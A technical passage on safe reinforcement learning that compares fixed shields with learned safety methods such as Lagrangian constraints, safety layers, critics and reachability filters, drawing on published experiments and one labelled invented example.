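Alshiekh and colleagues made a related convergence argument in 2017. They combined the shield and the environment into one Markov decision process, so algorithms that converge on ordinary processes also converge with a shield. Their argument also requires that the probabilities stay fixed over time if the shield picks a substitute at random, and that the learner observe the shield's memory if it has one. In the tank, for example, the shield tracks how long the valve has held its position. An agent that saw only a level of 50 litres couldn't tell whether its next command would move the valve or have no effect.

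Oh and colleagues add the comparison with the best safe policy. They argue that its absence from earlier work helped spread the belief that filters necessarily limit performance. Under their assumptions, that belief is wrong, and if a filtered agent performs badly, either its filter is too strict or the agent has not finished learning.

### A stopping check against a learned one

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe reinforcement learning methods. Their robot was a small car with two driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly along a circle without crossing the wall.

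Both of their filters used a fallback policy that they had trained with reinforcement learning, but they checked proposed actions differently:

- The rollout filter simulated the proposed action and then up to 100 steps of the fallback. If the car came almost to a stop without a collision, the filter allowed the action.
- The value-based filter asked a neural network whether the situation was safe. If the network's estimate fell below a threshold, the fallback took over.

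The value-based filter is a learned safety method, while the rollout filter is closer to the black-box Simplex design, with a fixed check around an untrusted fallback. The fallback in these tests had learned to slow down near obstacles, or to turn on the spot until they were out of view. It had not been trained to stop, and the researchers added a separate stop command for when the car was nearly still.

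"Shielded Baselines in Safe Reinforcement Learning" compares SAC trained behind each filter with SAC alone, in episodes that ended at the first violation, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an on-policy method that keeps expected cost within a budget. Each method ran with five random seeds, and the main comparison was at 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

| Method | Violations in Goal | Violations in Circle | Return in Goal | Return in Circle |
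|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout filter | None | None | Similar to SAC alone | Highest |
| SAC with value-based filter | Fewer than without a filter | Fewer than without a filter | Similar to SAC alone | Similar to SAC alone |
| SAC alone | Second most | Most | Matched by both filters | Below the rollout filter |
| CPO | Most | Second most | Much lower, but similar after longer training | Very low, but similar to SAC alone after longer training |

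The difference in violations supports the fixed check. Both filters had the same kind of learned fallback, but errors in the neural network let some unsafe actions through. The rollout filter didn't rely on an estimate, because it looked for a specific way to stop, but it needed an accurate simulation of the car. In an experiment run entirely in simulation, the prediction can match what happens next, but a model of a physical car can't guarantee that.

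The returns are consistent with the theorem but don't test it directly, because neither filter was perfect. The rollout filter could recognise an action as safe only if its particular fallback would stop afterwards, and the value-based filter made mistakes. The theorem also can't explain the higher return in Circle. SAC alone could have learned the same safe policy that SAC learned behind the rollout filter, so its best possible return was at least as high. It didn't find that policy within its training budget, which is evidence that the filter made learning easier on that task.

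Some details of the comparison favour the filters. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback beforehand for 2 million steps, far more than either task needed, and neither the step counts nor the violation counts include this training. They chose the value-based filter's thresholds by trying several on each task and keeping the best. The CPO agent also had a smaller network, with 64 units per hidden layer instead of 256, although the paper describes model capacity as identical. These details don't affect the rollout filter's record of zero violations, but they make the gap in training speed between CPO and the filtered agents harder to interpret.

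### When a shield speeds up learning

Shielded agents often learn faster, but the gain depends on how much time an unshielded agent would waste on unsafe actions. In the Circle task, driving faster earned more reward but made it easier to hit the wall, and training behind the rollout filter converged much sooner than the other methods. In the Goal task, many starting positions had a clear, direct route, and the filter made less difference to learning speed. Oh and colleagues suggest this explanation and leave the rate of convergence to future work.

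Alshiekh and colleagues found a similar pattern eight years earlier, in four kinds of task. In the hot-water tank, they trained agents with Q-learning and with SARSA, a related on-policy method. All the agents eventually found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In a simple driving simulation, a DQN agent had to steer clockwise around a block. The shielded agent learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of the experiment. Each crash also interrupted the unshielded agent's practice by restarting the car.

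Their grid-world experiments are harder to interpret. A robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order while avoiding walls and, depending on the map, bombs or a moving opponent. It could give the shield a ranked list of up to three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. The software then updated its estimates for the refused actions as well as the executed one. A list of one gave at least two updates whenever the shield intervened, and a list of three gave up to four. The shielded agents tended to learn faster, but the extra updates may explain part of this.

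On the larger map, the only agent to find the best route was a shielded one that proposed a list of three actions and received no penalty for refused actions. The agents that proposed a single action, or received penalties, were safe but settled on worse routes. On the smaller map, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions earned less reward than the other agents.

The penalty had the opposite effect here from the one Krasowski and colleagues found with the quadrotor, where penalties usually helped. Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain the difference or state how many runs each curve represents. The size of the penalty and the exploration method may matter. For a new task, it is sensible to train the agent both with and without a penalty before choosing the baseline.

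In the Atari game *Seaquest*, shielding made no difference to learning. The agent controls a submarine, collects divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced that deadline and also stopped the submarine from surfacing without divers while it had enough oxygen. The agent saw only the screen, while the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers from the simulator. With the shield, the agent never broke either rule and scored about the same as without it.

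Restricting exploration can also limit what an agent learns. Krasowski and colleagues point out that an unfiltered agent sometimes learns more about its environment because it tries unsafe actions. For example, a car that skids during training can learn from the skid, while a car whose filter prevents skidding cannot. Unfiltered training could therefore work better for some tasks in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. On a physical car, the filter has to be on from the first step, so the useful comparison is between filtered training runs that are all safe.

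## What does the baseline establish before a learned method is added?

If an agent trains behind a small shield and reaches its goal without ever breaking the safety rule, its engineers know that the task can be done under that rule. They could not be sure of this beforehand, because a rule may block the only route to the goal. Failure is harder to interpret, because the task may be impossible under the rule, the shield may block too much, or the agent may need more training.

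A clean run also tests the sensors or simulator that supply the state, the function that translates it for the check, and the actuators that carry out a substitute action, but only if the shield had to act. If a car never came near the obstacle, the absence of collisions is little evidence that its braking filter works. The simplest first test therefore needs no learning. Engineers can apply the filter to a policy that always accelerates. This policy reaches the limit every time, so any collision indicates a fault in the filter or its connections.

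The baseline also gives later methods a score to beat. If a method with a learned cost critic earns less reward than the shielded agent and breaks the rule more often, the team has no reason to keep it.

None of this shows that the policy has learned to be safe. While the filter works, a car whose policy always accelerates will never hit the obstacle, and its safety record will look the same as that of a car whose policy brakes in time.

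### Finding the cause of a violation

When a shielded agent breaks the rule, engineers can check a short list of possible causes: the written rule does not forbid the harm, the model leaves out something the system can do, the check received a wrong or late state, the running code differs from the rules that people checked, or the fallback did not act as assumed in the check. The policy is not one of them, because the shield is supposed to work with any policy. Engineers can replay the logged step, correct the fault and run the same policy again.

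A learned safety method is harder to debug than a simple shield because several parts change together. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on simulated balancing tasks. Their agents choose a control command and how long to hold it before the next update, since fewer updates reduce communication. The shield predicts the angle at the next update, and if that angle is too large, a standard linear controller takes over and updates at the shortest interval.

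The comparison method replaced the shield with a penalty whose weight rose whenever violations exceeded a budget. By the end of training on a pendulum, these agents spent an average of 43 percent of their steps beyond the angle limit, though results varied widely across the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. The best checkpoints from the same training averaged 8 percent. The policy, its value estimates and the penalty weight could all have changed after those checkpoints, and the violation count doesn't show which of them caused the increase.

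Haroon and colleagues also report zero violations for the shielded agents in the same comparison, but they take that figure "by construction" instead of measuring it. They note in their appendix that the proof for the backup controller does not by itself guarantee that the angle stays under the limit. A baseline should therefore use a monitor separate from the shield to count violations.

### Testing with the shield on and off

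To separate what the policy has learned from what the shield does for it, engineers can run four tests:

1. Train one group of agents with the shield and another without it, using the same starting states, reward, network size and number of steps.
2. Freeze every policy, then test it with the shield on and again with the shield off.
3. Record violations in training and in testing, the return, the intervention rate (the share of steps with an intervention), and the spread of each result over the random seeds.

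Where a violation could do damage, the unshielded training and testing have to take place in a simulator.

During unshielded tests, the shield can still run in the background and log the actions it would have blocked. This takes almost no extra work and can expose errors that shielded tests miss. If an agent breaks the rule and the shield would have blocked none of the actions that led to the violation, the shield has a gap.

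An agent that has no collisions in 100 independent tests could still have a true collision rate of up to about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 1,000 collision-free tests, that upper limit falls to about 0.3 percent. Running more tests on one policy doesn't replace training with more random seeds, because another training run may produce a different policy.

The numbers in this example are invented. A car must stop quickly and as close as possible to an obstacle without touching it. Each of three training methods produces ten agents, and each agent takes 100 tests with the shield and 100 without it.

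| Training (invented data) | Shield in test | Collisions in training | Tests with a collision | Mean return (range over seeds) | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Off | 412 | 6% | 81 (70 to 88) | – |
| No shield | On | 412 | 0% | 78 (71 to 84) | 4% |
| Shield | Off | 0 | 31% | 52 (9 to 87) | – |
| Shield | On | 0 | 0% | 86 (84 to 88) | 22% |
| Shield and penalty | Off | 0 | 1% | 84 (79 to 87) | – |
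| Shield and penalty | On | 0 | 0% | 85 (82 to 87) | 0.5% |

The score to beat is a return of 86 with no collisions in training or testing. A learned method that scores 87 has not clearly beaten it, because individual seeds of the baseline reach 88.

Not all of the agents behind that score have learned to stop. With the shield off, the agents collide in 31 percent of tests. Their returns average 52 but range from 9 to 87, so at least one agent drives well without the shield and at least one drives very poorly.

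Penalizing each intervention reduces the unshielded collision rate to 1 percent and the intervention rate to 0.5 percent. Return appears to fall by one point, which is well within the spread across seeds.

The table also shows why comparing only unshielded agents tested alone (81) with shielded agents tested behind the shield (86) would not be enough. A team that did so would attribute a five-point gain to the shield, but could not separate its effect during training from its effect during testing. Turning the shield on for agents trained without it lowered their score by three points, from 81 to 78. When both groups were tested with the shield on, the agents trained behind it scored eight points higher, at 86 compared with 78.

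### What 880 agents learned

Hamilton and colleagues ran this kind of test on a large scale, training 880 agents on three simulated tasks. One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. In the other two, one in two dimensions and the other in three, a small spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. A speed limit tightens as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.5 m/s at 150 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. Because the limit at 20 metres is slightly above the maximum docking speed, by the printed formulas an agent can obey the limit and still crash, so safety and success need separate scores.

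They tested four filters: a switch and a barrier filter, each with an explicit or an implicit safe set. The pendulum had only the implicit switch. The agents trained in five configurations:

- no filter and no safety penalty;
- no filter, with a penalty for breaking the rule;
- a filter without a penalty;
- a filter with a penalty for each intervention;
- a filter with the safe-action record, which stores the executed action.

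Agents were trained in each combination using ten seeds with PPO and ten with SAC. The total is 880 because the pendulum runs left out the second configuration. Each trained agent was then tested 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

Hamilton and colleagues mainly asked whether agents become dependent on the filter, by which they mean needing it to behave safely and successfully in deployment. They found that agents sometimes do. On the pendulum, PPO agents scored about 988 out of a possible 1,000 with or without the filter, unless they had trained on the executed action. Those that had kept the pendulum within its limits for all 200 steps with the filter on, but for an average of 65 steps with it off.

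Docking produced clearer cases. The table gives the results for PPO in two dimensions with the implicit switch.

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Interventions per test, filter on | Violations per test, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 191 | 144 |
| No filter, penalty | 91% | 93% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
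| Filter, penalty | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
| Filter, executed action | 2% | 0% | 456 | 90 |

Agents trained with the filter but no penalty docked in 92 percent of tests with the filter on and 34 percent with it off. A team that tested them only with the filter on would have thought they were among the best.

In the first row, agents trained without the filter docked in 73 percent of tests with it on and 27 percent with it off. A drop in performance when the filter is turned off therefore doesn't prove that an agent learned to depend on it, which complicates Hamilton and colleagues' claim that dependence can arise only when an agent trains with a filter. The agent may never have learned the speed limit, because without a penalty the training reward didn't account for that limit, whether the filter was on or off.

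The penalty made the largest difference, but it did not always stop agents from depending on the filter. Penalised agents trained with the explicit switch in three dimensions docked in 94 percent of tests with the filter and 93 percent without it. The same penalty failed in the case shown in the table above, perhaps partly because it was so small. An agent lost only 0.001 points for each step with an intervention, so 108 interventions took away about a tenth of a point, while docking earned a full point. Unfiltered agents lost at least 0.1 points for each step over the speed limit, or at least 100 times as much, so the two penalties are not directly comparable. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of penalty size to future work.

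Overall, they advise training without a filter and penalising violations or, if training itself has to be safe, using a filter and penalising interventions. They found that the explicit switch was the filter that most reliably produced agents able to operate without it. They also conclude that a good reward usually matters more than safe exploration. These findings are evidence against the idea that agents learn best with a shield. A physical spacecraft would still need one during training, because an unfiltered agent's mistakes could destroy the hardware.

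PPO gained more from filtering than SAC did, but that comparison is weak. SAC agents rarely docked in any configuration, partly because the task's designers had chosen its rewards with PPO in mind. Haroon and colleagues found the opposite on their pendulum, where PPO either fell back to the shortest interval or kept triggering the shield, while the off-policy algorithms learned well. A team should run the tests with its own algorithm before relying on either result.

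### How much of the difference is chance?

Hamilton and colleagues say that only some of the agents in a dependent group had become dependent, citing larger standard deviations as evidence. For docking rates, the standard deviation cannot show this, because the average determines it when every outcome is either a success or a failure. A success rate of 34.1 percent gives √(0.341 × 0.659) = 0.474, the value they report, whether about a third of the agents always docked or every agent docked about a third of the time. Results for each seed would distinguish the two cases.

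For each filter, the tables also list a separate group of PPO agents trained without any filter or penalty. In two dimensions, these four groups docked in 47, 37, 27 and 20 percent of tests with the filter off. No filter affected their training or those tests, so the 27-point range looks like ordinary variation between training runs. A gap of ten or twenty points between two filters should therefore count as weak evidence that one works better until someone replicates it.

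### Reading the intervention rate

An intervention rate near 100 percent usually means that the filter is either doing the task or preventing it. In Hamilton and colleagues' three-dimensional docking experiments, PPO agents trained with a penalty and no filter docked in 80 percent of tests without the filter. With the implicit barrier filter on, they docked in 3 percent, and the filter intervened on every step. Agents trained behind this filter in three different configurations had exactly the same average return and episode length when it was on, so the policies had almost no influence on the flight. Without the intervention count, an engineer might see the poor return and spend weeks tuning the learning algorithm instead of examining the filter.

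In one test, Haroon and colleagues fixed the pendulum's update interval at 0.40 seconds and let the agent learn only the control command. The shield fired on 80.6 percent of steps, each time switching to the backup controller and an interval of 0.05 seconds. The average interval was therefore 0.806 × 0.05 + 0.194 × 0.40, or about 0.118 seconds, which matches the reported result. The backup controller made most of the decisions but ran for only about a third of the time. When the agent could also choose the interval, the shield did not fire in the test, and the average interval rose to 0.396 seconds. This result comes from one seed, but the difference is large and the mechanism is clear.

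Intervention rates can be compared only between agents behind the same filter. In two-dimensional docking, penalised PPO agents trained without a filter broke the speed limit about once per test. The explicit switch intervened about once per test on such agents, while the explicit barrier filter intervened 135 times, because it starts to correct an agent well before the limit. An agent can therefore have a high intervention rate behind a barrier filter even if its policy is nearly safe without a filter.

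An intervention rate of zero also needs checking. If a filter never intervenes, turning it off should change nothing. But in three-dimensional docking with the explicit switch, penalised agents triggered no interventions and still had about one violation per test when the filter was off. Either the two counts measure different events or the switch was missing some violations. Running a silent shield in the unfiltered tests, which would record when it would have intervened without acting, would help to settle which.

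### Comparisons that favour the new method

Hamilton and colleagues began their study after trying to reproduce published results with the original code. They found that many comparisons had made the problem easier for the safe method. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They describe three faults:

- The safe agents started from a narrower range of situations, so they had less to learn.
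- Ordinary agents had to continue after events such as crashes and learn to recover from states that no real vehicle could recover from.
- Researchers tuned the settings of the safe method and left the ordinary method at its defaults.

Many papers showed a single training run, which lets an author pick the best of several. Hamilton and colleagues support using at least five seeds, and they used ten.

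Their introduction does not name the papers or give the number they tried to reproduce, so it is unclear from it how common the faults are. The faults are still easy to check for. A shielded baseline helps with the first and third if the team gives it the same starting states and tuning effort as the learned method. The second requires ending a simulated episode as soon as a crash occurs.

An ablation, a test that removes one part of a method, can also mislead if more than one thing changes. When Haroon and colleagues removed their shield, the pendulum's average update interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds across three seeds, and the drone strayed much further from its hover point. But removing the shield also removed the penalty for triggering it, and it removed the override in both training and testing. The override in testing probably explains little of the difference, since the shield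 had fired on fewer than 2 percent of steps in all three tasks. Testing the shielded agents with the shield off would settle this. A run that kept the penalty and removed only the override would show how much the penalty contributed.

### Training a policy that can manage alone

Some systems cannot keep their shield after training, for example because the check needs a large computer. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) developed SAILR for this case in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. SAILR starts with a backup policy that is safe from the initial state. At each step, it estimates the risk of taking the agent's action and then following the backup, and the risk of following the backup immediately. If the first risk exceeds the second by more than a threshold η, the backup takes over.

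Suppose η is 0.1 percentage points and the backup has a 2 percent risk of failure from the present state. An action that raises the risk to 2.5 percent triggers an intervention. If the agent reaches a state where the backup has a 60 percent risk, the filter allows an action with the same risk, because switching to the backup would not lower it. A filter with a fixed limit on total risk would refuse every action there.

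The agent's training data omits the rescue and ends the episode at the refused action, with a reward of −1. The best policy in this altered environment never triggers an intervention, as long as every state has at least one action that the filter accepts. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO can then learn to avoid interventions without a cost budget or a changing penalty weight.

Wagener and colleagues prove that the finished policy's risk without the filter is at most the estimated risk of the backup, plus η/(1 − γ), plus ε, where ε is how far the policy's return falls short of the best in the altered environment. (A further term covers errors in the risk estimate.) With γ = 0.99, a threshold η of 0.0001 adds one percentage point of risk. The ε term is much harder to keep small. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so returns can reach 100, yet a shortfall of just 1 makes the limit on risk meaningless.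 To add no more than one percentage point of risk, the policy's return has to be within 0.01 of the best. Engineers can rarely confirm this for a neural network, so they still need the unfiltered tests.

The filter can also reduce performance. If the best policy for the original task would trigger the filter with probability P, weighted towards early steps, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 2P/(1 − γ) on top of ε. With γ = 0.99 and P = 0.1 percent, this additional loss is at most 0.2 points out of 100.

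In two simulated tasks, SAILR had far fewer violations during training than three constrained methods. The first task rewarded a point-like robot for circling quickly inside a restricted area. The second rewarded a two-legged half-cheetah for running fast and required one of its links to stay within a range of heights.

In the half-cheetah task, one simple filter predicted the height of the link after the proposed action and stepped in if it was too near the limit. Agents trained with this filter had no violations during training but were consistently unsafe when they ran without it. Wagener and colleagues think the filter probably led agents into states where it refused every action. An agent cannot learn a safe choice in such a state. If it earns enough reward on the way there, the best policy for the altered environment can be to head straight for that state and accept the penalty. A version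 of the filter that planned several steps ahead produced agents that were consistently safe without it. This is another reason to confirm that a small shield leaves at least one allowed action in every reachable state.

Two later methods also aim to remove the filter after training. *CBF-RL* (2025) trains with a barrier filter and a reward term based on the same barrier. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. These demonstrations show that the behaviour can carry over to hardware, but they don't give a failure rate.

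*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains policies on labels from the filter so that they learn to reproduce its corrections. It then tests each policy for 100 episodes without the filter. Among the policies that controlled acceleration, only two variants, trained without one component of the method, collided on the training scenes. The others had no collisions there, but 100 episodes can't rule out a collision rate of a few percent, and new scenes could be harder.

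### Keeping the shield for good

If the filter can stay on after training, a policy's dependence on it is no longer a reason to reject the policy. Oh and colleagues recommend training a policy behind a filter and then deploying it with the same filter. Their theorem about the best safe return applies to the policy and filter together, not to the policy alone.

The agent should be deployed with the same filter it trained with, because it has learned what happens when that filter intervenes. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses this arrangement for robots in a competitive game. During training, each policy experiences the consequences of interventions and learns tactics that avoid unnecessary ones. The filter is also learned, so the paper supports keeping the policy and filter together but does not show that a fixed shield is reliable.

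In slides on SAILR, Wagener and colleagues treat the need for an external safety mechanism "forever" as a drawback of earlier methods. This drawback is serious if the mechanism must solve a large planning problem at every step. It matters much less for the water tank's four-row table or the car's single inequality, which a cheap processor can evaluate for as long as the machine runs.

The unshielded tests are worth running even if the shield will be permanent. A shield can lose a sensor or receive a wrong reading, and what happens next then depends on the policy's own behaviour. In the invented example, the penalised agents collide in 1 percent of tests without the shield and the unpenalised agents in 31 percent, although neither group collides with it. Their returns differ by one point, which may be chance, so a team would have good reason to deploy the penalised agents and leave the shield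 on.

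## What do learned safety methods add?

The forbidden states, model and fallback for the water tank's shield fit on about a page. For a robot that sees through a camera, there may be no known way to write them down. Learned safety methods get some of these parts from data, so engineers have to trust parts they can't inspect. A learned method can justify that trust by having fewer violations than the shielded baseline, earning more reward at the same level of safety, or working where no hand-written filter exists.

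### Constrained learning

Constrained learning puts the whole safety judgement inside the policy. Write J_r(π) for a policy's expected return and J_c(π) for its expected number of violations per episode. The agent has to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. Lagrangian methods turn the budget into a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and solve

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)].

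In practice, the software alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current price, so that each violation costs the agent λ points. It then measures the violation rate over recent episodes and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured J_c − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while violations exceed the budget and falls while they stay below it. CPO, the constrained method in Oh and colleagues' tests, has no price. It restricts each update to changes that should keep the expected cost within the budget.

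A budget of 0.01 violations per episode permits 10,000 violations over a million episodes. Short tests can easily miss a problem like this. If each episode has at most one violation, a policy that uses its whole budget has about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 episodes without any. *Turning Safety into Competence* points out that the violation rate can also change after training. A robot policy that stays within its budget against its training opponents may exceed it against a new one.

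Setting the cost budget d to zero doesn't turn the constraint into a shield. The measured cost can never be below zero, so the Lagrange multiplier can only rise or stay the same. Violations should become rarer as the multiplier rises, but it rises only when the agent commits more of them.

The Lagrange multiplier also lags behind the agent's behavior. Suppose the step size η is 10, the collision limit d is 0.01, and the agent collides in 5 percent of episodes for 50 updates. The multiplier rises by 0.4 per update, from zero to 20. If the agent then stops colliding, the multiplier falls by 0.1 per update and takes 200 updates to return to zero. The agent is overcautious for much of that time, and it may start colliding again once the multiplier is low.

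*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the current violation, which corrects the policy before the Lagrange multiplier has adjusted. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) updates the multiplier with a feedback controller that estimates and cancels disturbances. Both papers report steadier training, but neither adds a check on individual actions.

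Researchers disagree about whether each state needs its own Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the penalty for violating the constraint. The augmented Lagrangian work trains a network to set a multiplier for each state, and warns that the network can lose the multiplier it learned for a hazardous state as the policy changes. *EigenSafe* (2025) uses a single multiplier for all states and reports that this multiplier grew large enough to enforce the constraint.

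### The safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, put a learned judgement where a shield would go, between the policy and the actuators. Their safety layer tracks a measurable quantity, such as a temperature, and keeps it below a limit C. A small neural network g takes the state s and estimates how strongly each part of the action a affects that quantity. The predicted next reading is

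c(s, a) ≈ c̄(s) + g(s)·a,

where c̄(s) is the present reading. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the layer can find the nearest acceptable action without a search. If the policy proposes μ, the layer computes

k = max(0, (c̄(s) + g(s)·μ − C) / (g(s)·g(s)))

and executes μ − k g(s). The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit.

Suppose a server room is at 24°C with a limit of 25°C. The policy proposes slowing the fans by 1 unit and the pumps by 0.5, and the network estimates that each unit of slowing adds 2°C for the fans and 1°C for the pumps. The predicted temperature is 24 + 2 + 0.5 = 26.5°C, which is 1.5 degrees over the limit. Then k = 1.5/(2² + 1²) = 0.3, so the layer slows the fans by only 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 and the pumps by 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.2, which lowers the predicted temperature to 25°C.

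The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time, and it doesn't account for the range of the actuators. It also covers only one step ahead, which Dalal and colleagues consider reasonable for physical systems with some slack in the limits. They set that slack by hand; in their ball tasks, where the walls are 1 unit apart, corrections start 0.1 units from each wall.

For the braking car, a layer that tracked only the distance to the obstacle would intervene too late. At 20 m/s, the car covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second, and full braking shortens this by only 2.5 centimetres. With no slack, the layer would not change the throttle until the car was about 2 metres from the obstacle, although the car needs 40 metres to stop. To prevent this, an engineer would have to add about 40 metres of slack or use a signal that includes stopping distance, which is most of the work of writing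 the fixed filter.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on two ball tasks and two spaceship tasks, with ten random seeds each. Agents with the layer had no violations in any run. Reward shaping led to violations at all six margins tested, and on the spaceship tasks only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target. The count of zero violations excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that supplied the network's training data. The study also didn't compare the layer with a fixed filter, though one that capped velocity near a wall would have been easy to test in the ball tasks, where the agent sets the velocity directly and the walls never move.

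### Safety critics

A safety critic, or cost critic, covers a longer horizon than the safety layer. It estimates an action's long-run danger, and the filter compares that estimate with a threshold. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, train one with ordinary Q-learning and a special reward. Each safe step earns up to 1 point, with more for states further from danger, and entering a forbidden state brings a large penalty.

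Discounting makes the size of that penalty important. Suppose γ is 0.99, the penalty is 100, and a crash is certain in 200 steps. From the present state, the penalty counts for only about 13 points, while the safe steps before the crash can add up to 87. The critic would then score the state as safe even though a crash is certain. Sue and colleagues make the penalty grow over the episode at the rate that cancels the discount, so from the start of the episode it counts for the full 100 points and outweighs the 87.

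A learned filter executes the proposed action if a critic scores it above a threshold, and otherwise executes the action with the highest score. With a perfect critic, a threshold of zero keeps the system safe, but the proof doesn't cover a critic with errors, so engineers raise the threshold to compensate. In a simulated car task, a search over settings led to a threshold of 67.38. The filtered agent earned an average return of 7.1 with no violations, compared with 2.8 for a Lagrangian method that was also always safe. The comparison didn't include a fixed filter, so it doesn't show whether a learned filter improves on one.

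The researchers also tried the filter on a silicone limb that bends as heated coils contract. They considered an exact model of the limb intractable, and the best simulator they could train had an error of about 15 degrees, when the limb had to stay within 30 degrees. The filter kept the limb inside its limit, but only with the threshold at 90, which made it very conservative. The learned method helped here because it could work without an exact model, which a hand-written filter would have needed.

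*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) combines several critics with a closed-form correction like the safety layer's. The critics predict whether a four-legged robot will keep going for a set period ahead, and the filter uses a pessimistic average of their predictions. In simulation, this reduced catastrophic failures under pushes and on unfamiliar terrain while keeping returns competitive.

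### Learned reachability filters

A reachability filter estimates the worst moment of the future, assuming the system behaves as safely as it can from the next step on. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, define a harm score that is positive during a violation and zero or negative otherwise. The value of an action is the lowest peak harm still achievable after taking it:

Q(s, a) = max{harm(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)},

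where s′ is the next state. An action is safe if its value is zero or less.

For the car, the harm score could be the gap with its sign reversed. At 20 m/s with a 50-metre gap, full braking stops the car with 10 metres of the gap left, so the lowest achievable peak harm is −10. This is the braking filter's margin h with the opposite sign. Training a network on the car would therefore only approximate a one-line formula, but no such formula is available for a humanoid robot.

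FAITH trains one network to estimate Q and another, the backup actor, to propose the least harmful action. A third network outputs the corrected action directly, which is 18 times faster than scoring 1,025 random actions and picking the best. Zhang and colleagues state that the finished controller has no formal guarantee because of discounting and learning errors.

Reachability filters can also work from camera images. *AnySafe* (2025) describes the usual design, which runs through these steps:

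1. An encoder compresses the current image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state.
2. A world model, a network trained on recorded behaviour, predicts the latent state after the proposed action.
3. A value network estimates how close that state is to unavoidable failure.
4. If the value has the wrong sign, a learned safety policy takes over.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) adapts this design to barrier-style filtering, which needs smoother values than a switching filter does. It starts from recorded images, robot readings and actions, without a hand-designed state or equations of motion. People still have to decide what counts as a failure. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025), the failure labels come from the simulator, which a physical robot doesn't have.

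A camera may not show the quantity that safety depends on. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a cooking robot whose ordinary colour camera can't measure heat. More images from the same camera don't solve this, so the method adds other sensors during training. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that if the encoder loses information and gives a safe and an unsafe situation the same latent state, the filter must either accept both or refuse both.

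| Method | What engineers must trust | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian learning | The whole policy, because nothing checks its actions | The definition of a violation, the budget and the history of the price |
| Safety layer | The estimated effect of each action on the signal | The limit, the formula and the prediction error at every logged step |
| Safety critic | The long-range forecast and the substitute action | The penalty, the threshold and the logged scores |
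| Reachability filter | The value network and the backup actor | The harm score and, on small systems, the learned safe set beside the exact one |
| Camera-based filter | The encoder, world model, failure classifier and value network | The failure labels and the error rates on new images |

The safety layer is the easiest of these to audit because each prediction can be checked one step later. A critic's refusals are much harder to check, since nobody sees what the refused action would have done. Even for the safety layer, prediction error doesn't reliably show how well the layer works. Dalal and colleagues found that one way of collecting data gave more accurate predictions but a worse layer.

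### A learned filter beside an exact one

FAITH allows an unusually direct comparison because one of its tasks is simple enough to solve exactly. A point with limited acceleration moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but it is rewarded for moving towards targets 2 units away. Zhang and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and tested them on 4,096 episodes. The safety rates below include only starting states from which the point could stay safe.

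| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimal controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| Policy behind a barrier filter with the exact safe set | −219.40 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.64 | 100% |
| Policy behind a simplified barrier filter, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Policy behind a simplified barrier filter, loose setting | −187.46 | 0% |

The exact barrier filter performs slightly better than FAITH, and its safe set is provably safe. FAITH gets within about 0.6 percent of that filter's return without using the equations of motion. The simplified barrier filter does badly because its model assumes that the point can change velocity instantly, which is the same kind of mistake as a braking rule that ignores speed. A team that tested only the simplified filter might wrongly conclude that learning beats fixed rules from the poor results of a rule with the wrong model.

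FAITH raises the weight on safety during training up to a maximum, and the learned result also depended on that maximum. When the maximum was a quarter of the chosen value, the safety rate fell from 100 to 0.01 percent.

In a simulated car task from a standard benchmark, FAITH had no violations, while every baseline had some. The baselines did not include a stopping check, although Oh and colleagues' rollout filter had no violations in a similar task.

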